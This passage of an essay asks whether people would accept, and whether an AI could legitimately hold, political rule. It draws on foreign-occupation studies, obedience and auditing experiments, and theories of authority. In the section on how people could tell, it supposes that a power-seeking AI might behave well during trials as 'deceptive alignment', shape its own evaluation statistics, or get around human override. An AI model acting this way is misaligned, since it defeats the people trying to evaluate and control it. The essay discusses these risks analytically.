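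The timing of the attacks is another problem. Of 686 sabotage attacks with complete dates, only 32 happened before the Germans dismantled the line in early 1943. By then German troops had occupied the Vichy zone as well, and Resistance fighters could easily cross from one zone to the other to blow up a track. More than half of the recorded events came after the Allied landings of June 1944, when the Resistance was helping the Allies cut off German reinforcements.

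Kocher and Monteiro's argument seems stronger to me. It removes the evidence for Ferwerda and Miller's conclusion, but it doesn't show that governing through local people makes no difference. Sabotage is also a poor measure of legitimacy, because attackers choose targets that are worth hitting. People who resisted an AI ruler would presumably attack data centres and power lines. If a village had neither, we could infer little from the absence of attacks there about what the villagers thought of the ruler.

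Governing through locals can also start or deepen conflict among them. In *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, Monteiro and Kocher report a preliminary finding that both German repression and French resistance depended on how many left-wing and right-wing extremists lived in a place. This supports historians who regard much of the violence as a war among the French, in which the right used German protection to attack the left. It also fits Ferwerda and Miller's view that excluded groups were more likely to resist.

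### Blame in Afghanistan

People may also judge foreigners more harshly for the same harm. *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (Lyall, Blair and Imai, 2013) tested this in Afghanistan, where the Taliban were fighting the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), a NATO-led coalition of foreign troops. In early 2011, the researchers surveyed 2,754 men in 204 villages across five provinces where most people, like most of the Taliban, are Pashtun.

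Asking these men directly whom they supported could have been dangerous. On average three other people were present at each interview, and the survey company had to negotiate access with village elders, militia commanders and Taliban leaders. The researchers therefore used an endorsement experiment. They asked about four reforms that both ISAF and the Taliban had publicly backed, which concerned prisons, elections to district councils, the electoral commission and the anti-corruption office. Some men heard a proposal with no sponsor, while others heard that it came from the Taliban or from "foreign forces". Support for a sponsor is then:

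support = average rating with the sponsor named − average rating with no sponsor

Suppose, using invented numbers, that men rate the prison reform 3.5 out of 5 when it has no sponsor and 3.0 when foreign forces sponsor it. The reform is the same in both versions, so the half-point drop must be due to the foreign sponsorship. Researchers can therefore detect dislike of the foreign forces without anyone having to state it.

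Men whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Men whom the Taliban had harmed did not support ISAF any more than before, and an earlier version of the study by Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011) reports that they supported the Taliban only marginally less.

The researchers attribute this to intergroup bias, the tendency to judge one's own group more kindly than others. If a Taliban bomb kills a farmer, his neighbours may blame the circumstances of the war, but if a foreign air strike kills him, they may take it as proof that foreigners don't care about Afghan lives. The same bias should lead people to discount an outsider's good deeds, for instance by seeing a new well as a bribe.

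Nobody assigned the harm at random, so the men ISAF harmed may already have been closer to the Taliban. Lyall and colleagues considered several rival explanations, including which side controlled the area, earlier violence there and economic aid, and found only modest support for them. The survey also can't separate the effect of being foreign from that of being on the other side of a war. People might have given a peaceful foreign government more benefit of the doubt.

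Helping victims after the harm did seem to win back some support, though the evidence for ISAF comes from a small group of men because ISAF helped its victims haphazardly. Ordinary economic aid has a less encouraging record. *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime* (Lyall, Zhou and Imai, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 2,597 young people in Afghanistan, in which vocational training had little effect on which side they supported.

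### How far the analogy goes

Impartiality is the advantage of foreign rulers that carries over best to AI. Two communities that distrust each other may both prefer an outsider, and an AI has no family ties to either. But the Genoese would hardly have hired a magistrate trained by one of the feuding families. People would likewise ask who built the AI, and an American system might look no more neutral in a dispute between the United States and China than an American judge.

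The Afghan findings probably carry over too, because they fit what experiments show about machines. People tend to hold one algorithm's failure against other algorithms, much as Afghans may have taken one air strike as evidence about foreigners in general. If an AI ruler and human rebels each killed ten bystanders, only the AI might lose support. It could try to limit that loss by admitting fault and compensating families quickly, though evidence that this works is limited.

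An AI could also govern through human officials, as colonial powers did. Given the dispute over Vichy, it is uncertain whether this would reduce resistance overall. But the AI would have to choose which humans to give power to, and judging by France, the people it passed over could become its most determined opponents. An AI chosen for its neutrality would be especially likely to disappoint people by taking sides in this way.

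Other parts of the comparison fail. Foreign rulers usually had a homeland whose interests came first. Japan, for example, shipped large amounts of rice from Korea to feed its own cities. An AI has no people at home to feed, which would remove one of the best reasons to hate a foreign ruler. (Its owners might take the place of the homeland, or the AI might want the country's land and electricity for purposes of its own.)

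Foreign rulers also have a homeland to return to. Britain could leave India when ruling it became too costly, and still survive as a country. An AI that had built itself into every ministry and power station would have nowhere to withdraw to, so people could not count on outlasting it as they had outlasted many empires.

Genoa's families could accept a powerful stranger as podestà partly because he had only twenty soldiers and had to leave at the end of the year. An AI ruler has no such leaving date, which is the most serious limit on what we can learn from the podestà. The closest modern equivalent would be an AI that governed for a fixed term and that people could then switch off. The podestà's success is a reason to think people might accept that.

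Foreign rulers sometimes became natives, as the Normans did in England by marrying into local families and eventually adopting the language. An AI can speak the language from the first day, but it will never marry into local families. But living under an AI would not mean living under a rival nation. Koreans resented colonial rule partly because the rulers were Japanese, and some peoples might find it less humiliating to obey a machine than to obey their neighbours.

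## How people behave when a machine is in charge

Machines have rarely held authority over anyone for long, so there is much less evidence of how people behave under them than under foreign rule, where revolts, petitions and sabotage left records. But researchers have recorded how people behaved when working under an algorithm, a robot or an automated auditor, and several governments have used algorithms on citizens who had not volunteered.

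### Working for an algorithm

In February 2023, researchers invited 2,375 American workers on MTurk to answer a survey and then do a paid task. Workers said how much they would support using an algorithm instead of a human to decide on parole, food stamps, police patrols and other public matters. They were mostly against it, especially when the decision would punish somebody.

The workers then read about two jobs. One paid $1 for cataloguing short texts. The other paid $3 for rating the tone of comments and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later they learned which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff, such as Danielle, had decided. In fact the researchers had assigned both the boss and the result at random, and the work was the same under either name.

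The workers' task, which was also part of the experiment, was to read eight expert comments and rate how positive each one was. Some got mostly hopeful comments about AI, others got mostly gloomy ones, and the rest got comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like an unrelated employer asked them again about algorithms in government, and 1,502 completed this last survey.

Working for the algorithm did not detectably change workers' support for AI in public policy. The estimated effect was at most 0.010 points, while reading the hopeful comments raised support by about 0.044 points on the same scale. Whether the algorithm had given workers the job they wanted made no detectable difference either.

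Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort than those with a human boss. They may also have made more mistakes, though the evidence for that is weaker. Nearly three quarters of them still remembered days later that an algorithm had assigned them. It is therefore hard to attribute the lack of change in their political views to inattention.

Some workers who missed out on the better job complained. One wrote, "An algorithm doesn't know me personally", as one would expect if people want decisions to take account of the individual. But another made a similar complaint about a person: "Danielle has no idea who I am or what I can do". People who seem to object to machines may partly be objecting to being turned down.

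### Whether people will simply get used to it

The experiment is evidence against the idea that any contact with an algorithmic boss makes people more supportive of algorithms in government. This is a simple version of the argument, made by some technology experts, that people will accept machines in authority once they are used to them. The experiment also counts somewhat against König's suggestion that good experiences with commercial AI could make people more open to AI in government. The workers seem to have thought that a decision about a $3 job had no bearing on parole or visas.

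However, this is a weak test of a claim about habit, because the job took about eight minutes, which is too short to get used to anything. The algorithm also did nothing that governments do. Someone might well come to trust a machine with benefit claims after it had handled hers correctly for five years, even if working for an algorithm had never changed her mind about that.

Reading comments about AI changed workers' views of it, and the change lasted for days. Initially sceptical workers became more favourable after reading hopeful comments, and initially favourable workers became less so after reading gloomy ones. The largest shifts were on practical matters. Hopeful comments made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and gloomy ones made them 8 points less likely. Neither had much effect on views about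 parole or restraining orders, where support for AI was already lowest. An AI government might therefore persuade people to let it handle inspections long before it could persuade them to let it decide parole.

The experiment took place a few months after ChatGPT came out, when only 15% of these workers were familiar with it, so eight comments may have been a large part of what they had read about AI. People who have since used chatbots for years probably have firmer opinions. Familiarity has grown enormously since 2023, yet most Americans in the polls described earlier insisted on human control, which suggests that familiarity alone is not enough to make people accept machine rule.

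### Orders from a robot

A more direct way to study obedience is to have a machine give orders that people don't want to follow. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. In the original version, more than half continued to the highest voltage. Several teams have since put a robot in the experimenter's place.

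The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes a gentler version from the University of Manitoba, where participants spent up to 80 minutes renaming computer files. The researchers told them three times that they could leave whenever they wanted. Anyone who tried to stop heard increasingly firm prods, from "Please continue" to "The experiment requires that you continue". The experimenter was either a man in a lab coat or a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some suspected that it was broken but kept renaming files.

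The Manitoba team then tried other machines, including a disc-shaped robot and one that looked like a computer server. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) found no sign that the robot's form affected obedience. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) repeated the file-renaming task in Poland with a larger humanoid robot.

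In another Polish experiment, *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023), either a robot or a professor told participants to press ten buttons in turn, each supposedly giving a stronger electric shock to a "student" who was really an actor. The table shows how many people obeyed to the end.

| Experiment | Task | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a robot |
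|---|---|---|---|
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Renaming files | 86% | 38% to 50%, depending on the robot |
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | 75% | 63% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving apparent shocks | 90% | 90% |

The identical figures in the last row are weaker evidence than they look. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, each group had only 20 people, two of whom refused. With groups that small, the true rates could easily differ by more than 15 points in either direction. The shocks also stopped at a supposed 150 volts for ethical reasons, a third of Milgram's maximum, so participants never faced the orders they would have been most likely to refuse.

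People can also obey a machine while putting in less effort. SWPS University, where Maj works, reports that people renamed an average of 355 files under the human, at 23 seconds per file, and 224 under the robot, at 82 seconds per file. (At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take five hours, so a few very slow participants probably inflated that average.) This fits the American experiment, in which people also did the job but worked less hard for an algorithm.

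In all of these experiments, a human institution stood behind the robot, which is a confound. Participants had signed up with a university and knew that its researchers had put the robot in charge. In Manitoba, a person in the next room was also secretly controlling it. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers' own suggestion that participants may have shifted the authority from the robot to a person. If so, they obeyed the robot much as passengers obey a recorded announcement at a railway station, where the authority belongs to the railway rather than the recording.

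In one of Milgram's own variations, only 4 of 20 participants went to the end when the orders to increase the shocks came from someone who appeared to be just another volunteer. People might be just as unlikely to obey a robot that nobody had put in charge. The experiments are therefore some evidence of how people would treat an AI that a parliament had appointed, but very little evidence of how they would treat one that had seized power.

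Two other experiments come a little closer to testing the robot's own authority. Agrawal and Williams placed a robot at the exit of a building to tell people which way to go. About 60% did as it said, although nobody had told them it had any right to give orders. But people may have assumed that whoever ran the building had put it there. Saunderson and Nejat had a robot try to persuade people to change their answers in memory and attention tests. It was more successful when it acted as their equal than when it controlled their rewards and penalties. Having power over people may therefore make a machine less persuasive, which would be a problem for an AI ruler that relied on advice instead of commands.

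### An automated auditor

Governments mostly monitor people by requiring them to report information, such as their income, and checking some of the reports. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine checks their reports.

In December 2023, 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany each privately drew a card with a number from 1 to 6 and reported the number on a computer. One winner per session received €15 times the number reported, so it paid to exaggerate. Unknown to the students, 95 of the 100 cards carried a 2, so the researchers could tell who was lying. The winner then faced an audit. If *r* is the reported number and *a* the actual one:

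chance of a check = *r*/10

chance of a penalty, once checked = (*r* − *a*)/*r*

overall chance of a penalty = (*r* − *a*)/10

A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of being penalized and receiving only €15, and a 60% chance of keeping €90. That comes to €60 on average, compared with €30 for telling the truth. In financial terms, anyone willing to take the risk should have reported a 6.

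Either the experimenter or an algorithm carried out the audit, and both followed the same rules. Some students were told the rules and others were not, so that the experiment could also test whether secrecy mattered.

| Auditor | Rules | Honest | Exaggerated somewhat | Reported a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Explained | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Algorithm | Explained | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
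| Human | Secret | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Algorithm | Secret | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

Students who knew the rules behaved almost identically towards the human and the algorithm. When students didn't know the rules, those who cheated did so by a larger amount with the algorithm than with the human, and nearly half of that group claimed the maximum. The share of students who cheated did not differ significantly between the four groups.

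Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that lying to a person feels wrong, whereas lying to a machine feels more like placing a bet. Once people know the exact odds of an audit, lying to either one is a bet, so the difference disappears. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison between the two auditors under secret rules rests on only 39 cheaters and is barely significant. The effect of secrecy on those who faced the algorithm is much clearer. A person still looked at the winner's card in the algorithm's sessions, so a fully automated audit might have had a larger effect.

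Tax offices keep many of their audit rules secret so that people can't exploit them. If an AI did the same, those who cheated might cheat by larger amounts, while an AI that published its rules might do no worse than a human tax office. Earlier experiments found that explaining how an algorithm works does little to make people choose it, but explaining an auditor's rules seems to affect how people treat the auditor. A very capable AI could make it irrelevant whether the rules are secret by checking every transaction. People would then pay because cheating was hopeless, whether or not they thought the AI had a right to their money.

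### Exam grades, sensors and child benefits

Outside the laboratory, the best-known cases are public revolts against algorithms. These cases are useful because the people involved had something real to lose, but they are not a fair sample, since an algorithm that chooses whom to audit rarely makes the news. In each case, it helps to know whether people were resisting the machine, its results or the officials who used it, and whether they could appeal or leave.

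In 2020 the pandemic led the British government to cancel school exams. In England, the exams regulator calculated grades with a formula that combined teachers' rankings of their pupils with each school's past results. The formula gave almost 40% of A-level entries a lower grade than teachers had proposed. A brilliant pupil at a school that rarely got top grades could lose a university place because of how earlier pupils had done. Students protested and cursed the algorithm on their placards. Four days after the results came out, the government dropped it and gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher.

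Most of the protesters' anger was probably about the results, though their placards named the algorithm. Teachers' grades were generous, and the share of entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third, so pupils had little reason to complain about human judgement. They did have a good objection to the algorithm's method, which judged them partly by their school, but the same objection would have applied to a committee of officials using the same formula. Pupils could not appeal for themselves, and schools could appeal only on narrow grounds. Pupils could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most university places that year.

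In Toronto, people resisted before a machine had decided anything. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, announced plans for a waterfront district where sensors would collect data to manage energy, parking and waste. Residents, journalists and activists objected to the surveillance, and many asked why a private company should have so much influence over part of a city. They objected mainly to the company and its control of the data, much as social media users object to a few firms setting the rules of speech. People could have chosen not to live in the district, but passers-by could hardly have avoided the sensors. Opponents could also press elected politicians and the public agency in charge to reject the plan.

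Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, blaming the economic uncertainty of the pandemic. Public opposition had already delayed the project and made it smaller, and it is unclear whether the company would have gone ahead without the pandemic.

The Dutch child-benefit scandal did by far the most harm. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits, in some cases tens of thousands of euros. An algorithm helped select claims for investigation, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. But officials and politicians chose to pursue parents so harshly, often over small paperwork mistakes.

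Parents could not have resisted the algorithm at first, because most of them didn't know it existed. They fought the demands for money and the officials who made them. They had a legal right of appeal, but for years the courts upheld the tax authority's strict reading of the law, and moving away would not have cancelled the debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Two months later, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party was again elected the largest in parliament, and he stayed in office. The scandal therefore did not make most voters reject the people who had led the government, let alone the state's use of algorithms.

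These revolts suggest that people resist bad results, and that they can win when an elected government has to worry about them. None is good evidence that people resist machines as such. English pupils won in only four days because ministers could reverse the decision and feared the consequences of keeping it. Pupils under an AI ruler might be just as angry but have no one to pressure in that way.

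### Line calls and strike zones

Professional tennis is a clear example of people accepting a machine's decisions. Cameras track the ball and a computer works out whether it landed in or out. From 2006, players at major tournaments could use this system to challenge a line judge's call. Many tournaments have since replaced line judges with it, including Wimbledon in 2025. Players at these tournaments can no longer challenge a line call, because the system that used to decide challenges now makes the calls.

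Players still complain. At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator accidentally switched off part of the system during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. When a ball landed clearly out, the system made no call, and the umpire had the point replayed. Pavlyuchenkova was furious, since an out call would have won her the game. The tournament apologised and made sure that operators could not switch the system off during play, but it did not bring back the line judges. This is some evidence against the view that people abandon an algorithm once they see it fail, though a person had caused this failure.

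Baseball has kept a larger role for humans. Umpires in Major League Baseball still call balls and strikes, but since the 2026 season the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to appeal to a tracking system, whose decision is final. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. The minor leagues had also tried letting the system call every pitch, and the league said that players strongly preferred challenges. This reverses the usual idea of a human in the loop, in which a machine makes the routine decisions and a person can overrule it.

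Sport seems to suit machines partly because where the ball landed is a matter of fact, and everybody agrees that this fact should settle the call. Players also can't know in advance whom an error will favour, so they all have reason to want an accurate system, much like the participants who chose an unbiased AI when they didn't know which way the human's bias would go. Tennis players also had years to get used to the technology in the same job that it would later take over. This supports the idea of habituation more strongly than the experiment with MTurk workers counts against it.

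The electronic line-calling system in tennis only applies rules that people wrote, and the people who run the sport can remove it. A player who dislikes the system can't appeal a line call or easily leave professional tennis, but she can argue for changing the rules next season. An AI ruler would be more like a system that also decided how wide the court should be, and perhaps who should win. People's acceptance of machine line calls tells us very little about whether they would accept an AI ruler.

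### Albania's AI minister

Albania appears to have gone much further by appointing an AI to its government. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the state's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister in charge of public procurement, which has a long history of corruption in Albania. *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, published that month by the Tirana Times, quotes his promise of tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

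Rama's argument resembles Genoa's reason for hiring a podestà, because software, like an outside official, has no local relatives to favour. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, which relays a New York Times report, quotes him as saying, "We are a country where we are all related".

In practice, Diella works as an assistant and doesn't govern anything. According to the same report, it helps citizens apply for public services online, which removes an opportunity for officials to demand bribes. Its planned work summarising bids for government contracts had not yet begun. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* adds that the government will not delegate procurement to Diella alone, and the presidential decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting Diella up and running it.

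Diella's larger role keeps being delayed. Albania's economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the government aimed to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* still described evaluating tenders as something Diella would "eventually" help with. Meanwhile, Diella has appeared in a video presenting the government's new model for centralised purchasing, as 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports, and Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

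The resistance has mostly been to Rama and his government. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Artan Fuga, a member of Albania's Academy of Sciences, told the German broadcaster DW that the appointment was a political distraction, which had the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's programme. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, is suing for €1 million in damages over the use of her image, DW reports. None of them had to obey a decision by Diella, so we can't infer from their objections how Albanians would respond to one.

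Criminal accusations have also cast doubt on the claim that Diella is incorruptible. IntelliNews reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that built it of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The accusations concern the officials, not the software, and for now an Albanian company that loses a contract unfairly still has to complain about a person. But people who could rig a tender might also be able to influence how software scores the bids, or which bids it receives.

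## Whether an AI could have a rightful claim to be obeyed

Surveys and experiments can't settle whether an AI would have normative legitimacy, the actual right to rule. An AI that had taken power would seem to have a weak claim, since it would lack the consent that Locke required. Its strongest claim would rest on a theory that doesn't require consent, and one of the best known is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's theory to government by AI.

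### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify people in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority earns obedience by helping people do what they already have reason to do. For example, pilots have reason to avoid collisions whether or not anyone tells them to. They do this far better by obeying an air traffic controller than by each working out a safe route, so the controller has authority over them even if they never agreed to it.

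Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out three conditions for this kind of authority:

- The normal justification thesis: people are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them if they accept the authority's directives as binding than if they try to follow those reasons directly.
- The independence condition: on the matter in question, it is better for people to comply with reason than to decide for themselves.
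- The knowability condition: people can find out, through reasonable inquiry, that the authority meets the other two conditions.

None of these conditions requires the authority to be human. A highly competent AI could probably satisfy the normal justification thesis when deciding how high to build a sea wall or which drugs to approve. But competence would not be enough, because the AI would also have to serve the reasons of the people it ruled. An AI that ran the economy well in order to build data centres for itself could fail this test.

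The theory also explains why people should obey such an AI when they disagree with it. On this view, a directive replaces the reasons that the authority has already weighed, so people shouldn't simply add it to their own list of pros and cons. Suppose, for illustration, that a citizen picks the better of two options 60% of the time and an AI does so 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They disagree in 42% of cases: 36% where only the AI is right (0.9 × 0.4) and 6% where only she is (0.1 × 0.6). The AI is therefore right in six out of seven disagreements. If she obeys it only when she agrees with it, she is right 60% of the time, the same as she would be without it.

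The philosopher Travis Quigley accepts that this kind of service matters but denies that it justifies complete deference, because a habit of obeying that people can still break would probably lead to better outcomes. The citizen might do better than 90% by obeying the AI except when it makes an obvious mistake, such as ordering her to evacuate towards a flood. If Quigley is right, even excellent service gives people only a reason to obey by default, which is much weaker than a duty to obey.

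The independence condition limits the AI's authority further. An AI might be much better than couples at predicting which marriages will last, but most people would think it more important to choose their own spouse. Political cases are harder because, as Placani points out, people may have no way to weigh acting on better reasons against deciding for themselves. What schools teach about religion or history could easily be such a case.

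An AI's authority would therefore be patchy, strong over sewers and probably nonexistent over whom to marry. It would also vary between people. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz suggested that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. An AI ruler would presumably claim authority over everyone, on whatever it chose to regulate, which is far more than the service conception could give it. (Human governments also tend to claim more authority than this theory would grant them.)

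### How people could tell

The knowability condition is the hardest for a very capable AI to meet. It requires people to have reliable grounds for believing that an authority is legitimate, because without them, people who obey it would be doing the right thing only by luck.

They don't need to understand the authority's reasoning, because they can look at its record. Few citizens can follow a central bank's models, but they can see whether prices are stable. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers whether this would work for a superintelligent authority and finds several obstacles:

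- The AI might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. If incomes doubled in twenty years under the AI, they might have tripled under someone else.
- It could anticipate and shape the statistics by which people judged it.
- It might be the only one able to tell whether those statistics captured what people cared about. A survey might show that people were more satisfied with life while missing something they had lost.

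A trial in which an AI governed some regions and humans governed others could provide the missing comparison. But an AI that wanted power would have reason to govern well during the trial. Rost cites research on "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its makers' goals during evaluation and pursues different ones once deployed. People could ask other AIs to check, but they would need to know that those AIs were trustworthy too. Better methods of reading an AI's internal workings might eventually show whether it was sincere, but existing methods give only a partial picture.

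Authority that nobody can recognize seems of little use to the people under it. They could not distinguish a ruler that served them from a clever impostor, and would have the same grounds for obeying both. This is a problem for any defender of AI rule who drops the knowability condition and holds that an AI may have authority even if nobody can tell.

Placani raises a different objection, which also applies to human authorities. Knowing that an authority meets the conditions gives people reason to act as if it were legitimate, but not necessarily to believe that it is. This seems unconvincing if legitimacy simply consists in meeting the conditions. But the distinction is useful here, because citizens could sensibly follow an AI's tax policy on the working hypothesis that the AI is legitimate, without believing that it had a right to their money. In the terms used earlier, they would accept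 the AI, but it would still lack descriptive legitimacy.

The service conception makes a fairly good case for giving an AI authority over a limited task whose results people can check. Its case for an AI ruler is much weaker, because the more areas the AI controlled, the fewer independent ways people would have to check it.

### Being right and being in charge

Even if people could tell that an AI governed better than they would, the American philosopher David Estlund would deny that this gave it the right to govern. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which these are. But he rejects the inference from expertise to authority, which he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a dietitian may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but this doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

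In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He also argues that people could reasonably object to rule by any proposed group of experts, for instance because its members might share an unnoticed bias. An AI trained on data that nobody has fully read might have such a bias too. People would also have to agree on which AI should rule, and models from different companies give different answers to moral dilemmas.

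A follower of Raz could reply that the independence condition explains why the dietitian has no authority over a man, since what he eats is his own business. The reply works less well for his pension. An adviser might manage it much better, and he might not care about managing it himself, yet most people would still say that she needs his permission. The air traffic controller seems different because pilots can't avoid one another unless somebody is in charge, but that need doesn't settle who should hold the authority. Estlund's objection therefore seems right about a good deal of expertise, and the service conception is most persuasive where people need to coordinate.

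*The threat of algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) builds on Estlund's argument. "Algocracy" is government by algorithm, and the threat is that public decisions come to depend on systems that leave people little opportunity to take part in those decisions or understand them. If people must be able to follow the rationale for a decision that affects them for it to be legitimate, then accurate but incomprehensible decisions are not legitimate. Danaher considers both resisting and accommodating such systems, but doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things we value about how societies make decisions. If a government refused to use algorithms, for example, its citizens might receive worse medical care.

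It is unclear how much comprehension legitimacy needs, since hardly anyone understands the whole tax code. Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. A judge's 200-page opinion may be tedious, but a diligent reader can follow it. An AI's reasoning may be opaque only because people lack the right tools to inspect it. It would be incomprehensible if no human could follow it even with full access. Danaher's objection is much stronger against an AI whose reasoning is incomprehensible, and an AI that governed far better than people might well do so because of reasoning they couldn't follow.

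*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights and their own obligations to the public. Since algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have these obligations in the relevant sense, it concludes that the standards of legitimacy for human rulers don't apply to them. But this doesn't obviously give an AI a claim to be obeyed. Those standards don't apply to a flood either, and nobody has a duty to obey a flood. People governed by an AI that had no obligations to them might reasonably ask why they should have a duty to obey it.

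### The right body and the right procedure

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that using power over people raises objections even when it serves good ends. It can limit their freedom, make them unequal and stop them shaping their society together. Good results might outweigh these objections, but they are fully answered only if power serves justified ends (Lazar's "what" standard), follows proper procedures ("how") and is held by those with the authority to use it ("who").

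Lazar's example of the last standard is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps to record who had been near whom, but the apps would only work well with a system that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but that manual contact tracers could not use. Lazar objects that this wasn't the companies' decision to make, even if they struck the right balance between privacy and public health.

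An AI ruler could meet much of Lazar's "how" standard by treating like cases alike, giving reasons and hearing appeals more consistently than most governments do. But Lazar also expects those in power to face review and possible dismissal for persistent misconduct, and people could not readily dismiss an AI ruler. The "who" standard is harder to meet, because authority over an institution that matters a great deal to people should come from those people. Suppose a parliament granted an AI such authority by a fair vote. Forty years later, most citizens would have had no part in that vote and no way to reverse it, so it is doubtful that the authority would still come from them.

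This assumes that the AI itself holds the power, which isn't true of all software. According to Lazar, something very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control. Tax software is under the tax office's control, so the objection should go to the tax office. An AI ruler would meet all three conditions, so it would very likely hold the power itself.

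Lazar adds a duty to explain. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that authority depends partly on people knowing, or reasonably believing, that the ruler has it. This resembles the knowability condition, except that a community must be able to judge. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, he requires that its reasonably competent members be able to determine whether those in power use that power legitimately and with proper authority.

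The duty is therefore more about giving the community what it needs to judge the system as a whole than about explaining every decision. Experiments on giving reasons suggest that a mother may be satisfied by a letter telling her why her daughter didn't get a daycare place, but the public could receive a million such letters and still not know whether the AI favoured certain districts. *Beyond transparency* adds that explanations can leave the public dependent on AI experts and officials. The mother may learn that choosing a different daycare centre would have got her daughter a place, but not who made the rule or how to change it.

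### Superiors and masters

Some philosophers object to the relationship between ruler and ruled, however well the ruler governs. Niko Kolodny argued in *Rule Over None* (2014) that people have a strong interest in not being anyone's social inferior. If one person has power over others and they have no comparable influence over him, they are his inferiors, even if he is kind. Democracy helps because everyone has an equal opportunity to influence decisions, so no citizen is simply subject to another's will.

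Kolodny's concern is with inferiority to other people, so taken literally it doesn't apply to a ruler that is not a person. People have to plan around the tides, for example, without feeling humiliated. An AI might even reduce inferiority among people. If it governed everyone alike, no politician or tycoon could hold power over anyone else, and all humans would be equally powerless.

However, an AI ruler, unlike a tide, would give orders, punish those who ignored them, and judge for itself what people deserved, which is much closer to what people resent in a human superior. If it turned out to have interests and feelings of its own, the case for treating it as a person would be stronger, and so would Kolodny's objection. If it were only a tool, the people who controlled it would be everyone else's superiors. The objection therefore fails only against an AI that is independent of its makers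 and unlike a person in the ways that matter, and it is uncertain whether a ruler could be both.

The objection from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, applies whether or not people are the ruler's equals. Philip Pettit, its best-known modern defender, holds that people are free only if nobody has the uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives. A slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Pettit allows that groups such as companies and states can dominate people, so a dominating agent needn't be a human being.

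This objection applies to an AI ruler almost by definition, since people could not readily overrule it. Rost argues that it applies even to a much milder arrangement, in which the AI has a limited task, humans may legally override it, and they must periodically renew its mandate. The right to override the AI gives people little protection if it is capable enough to get around them. When a human institution dominates people, republican theorists recommend replacing its officials or tightening oversight, but these remedies don't help if the domination comes from the AI's greater ability. Rost acknowledges that standards drawn from democratic and republican theory might be biased against such an AI, but answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, which suggests that they aren't.

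The main dispute is whether an AI's power over people makes them less free even if it will never abuse that power. Suppose its makers could prove that the chance of arbitrary interference was one in a billion each year. Some philosophers measure freedom by the risk of interference, and on their view people might be freer under this AI than under any elected government. Republican philosophers would still consider these people unfree, because they would be subject to a power they could not control. Nobody can offer such a proof today, so both sides currently have reason to object to an AI ruler.

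### The case for handing over

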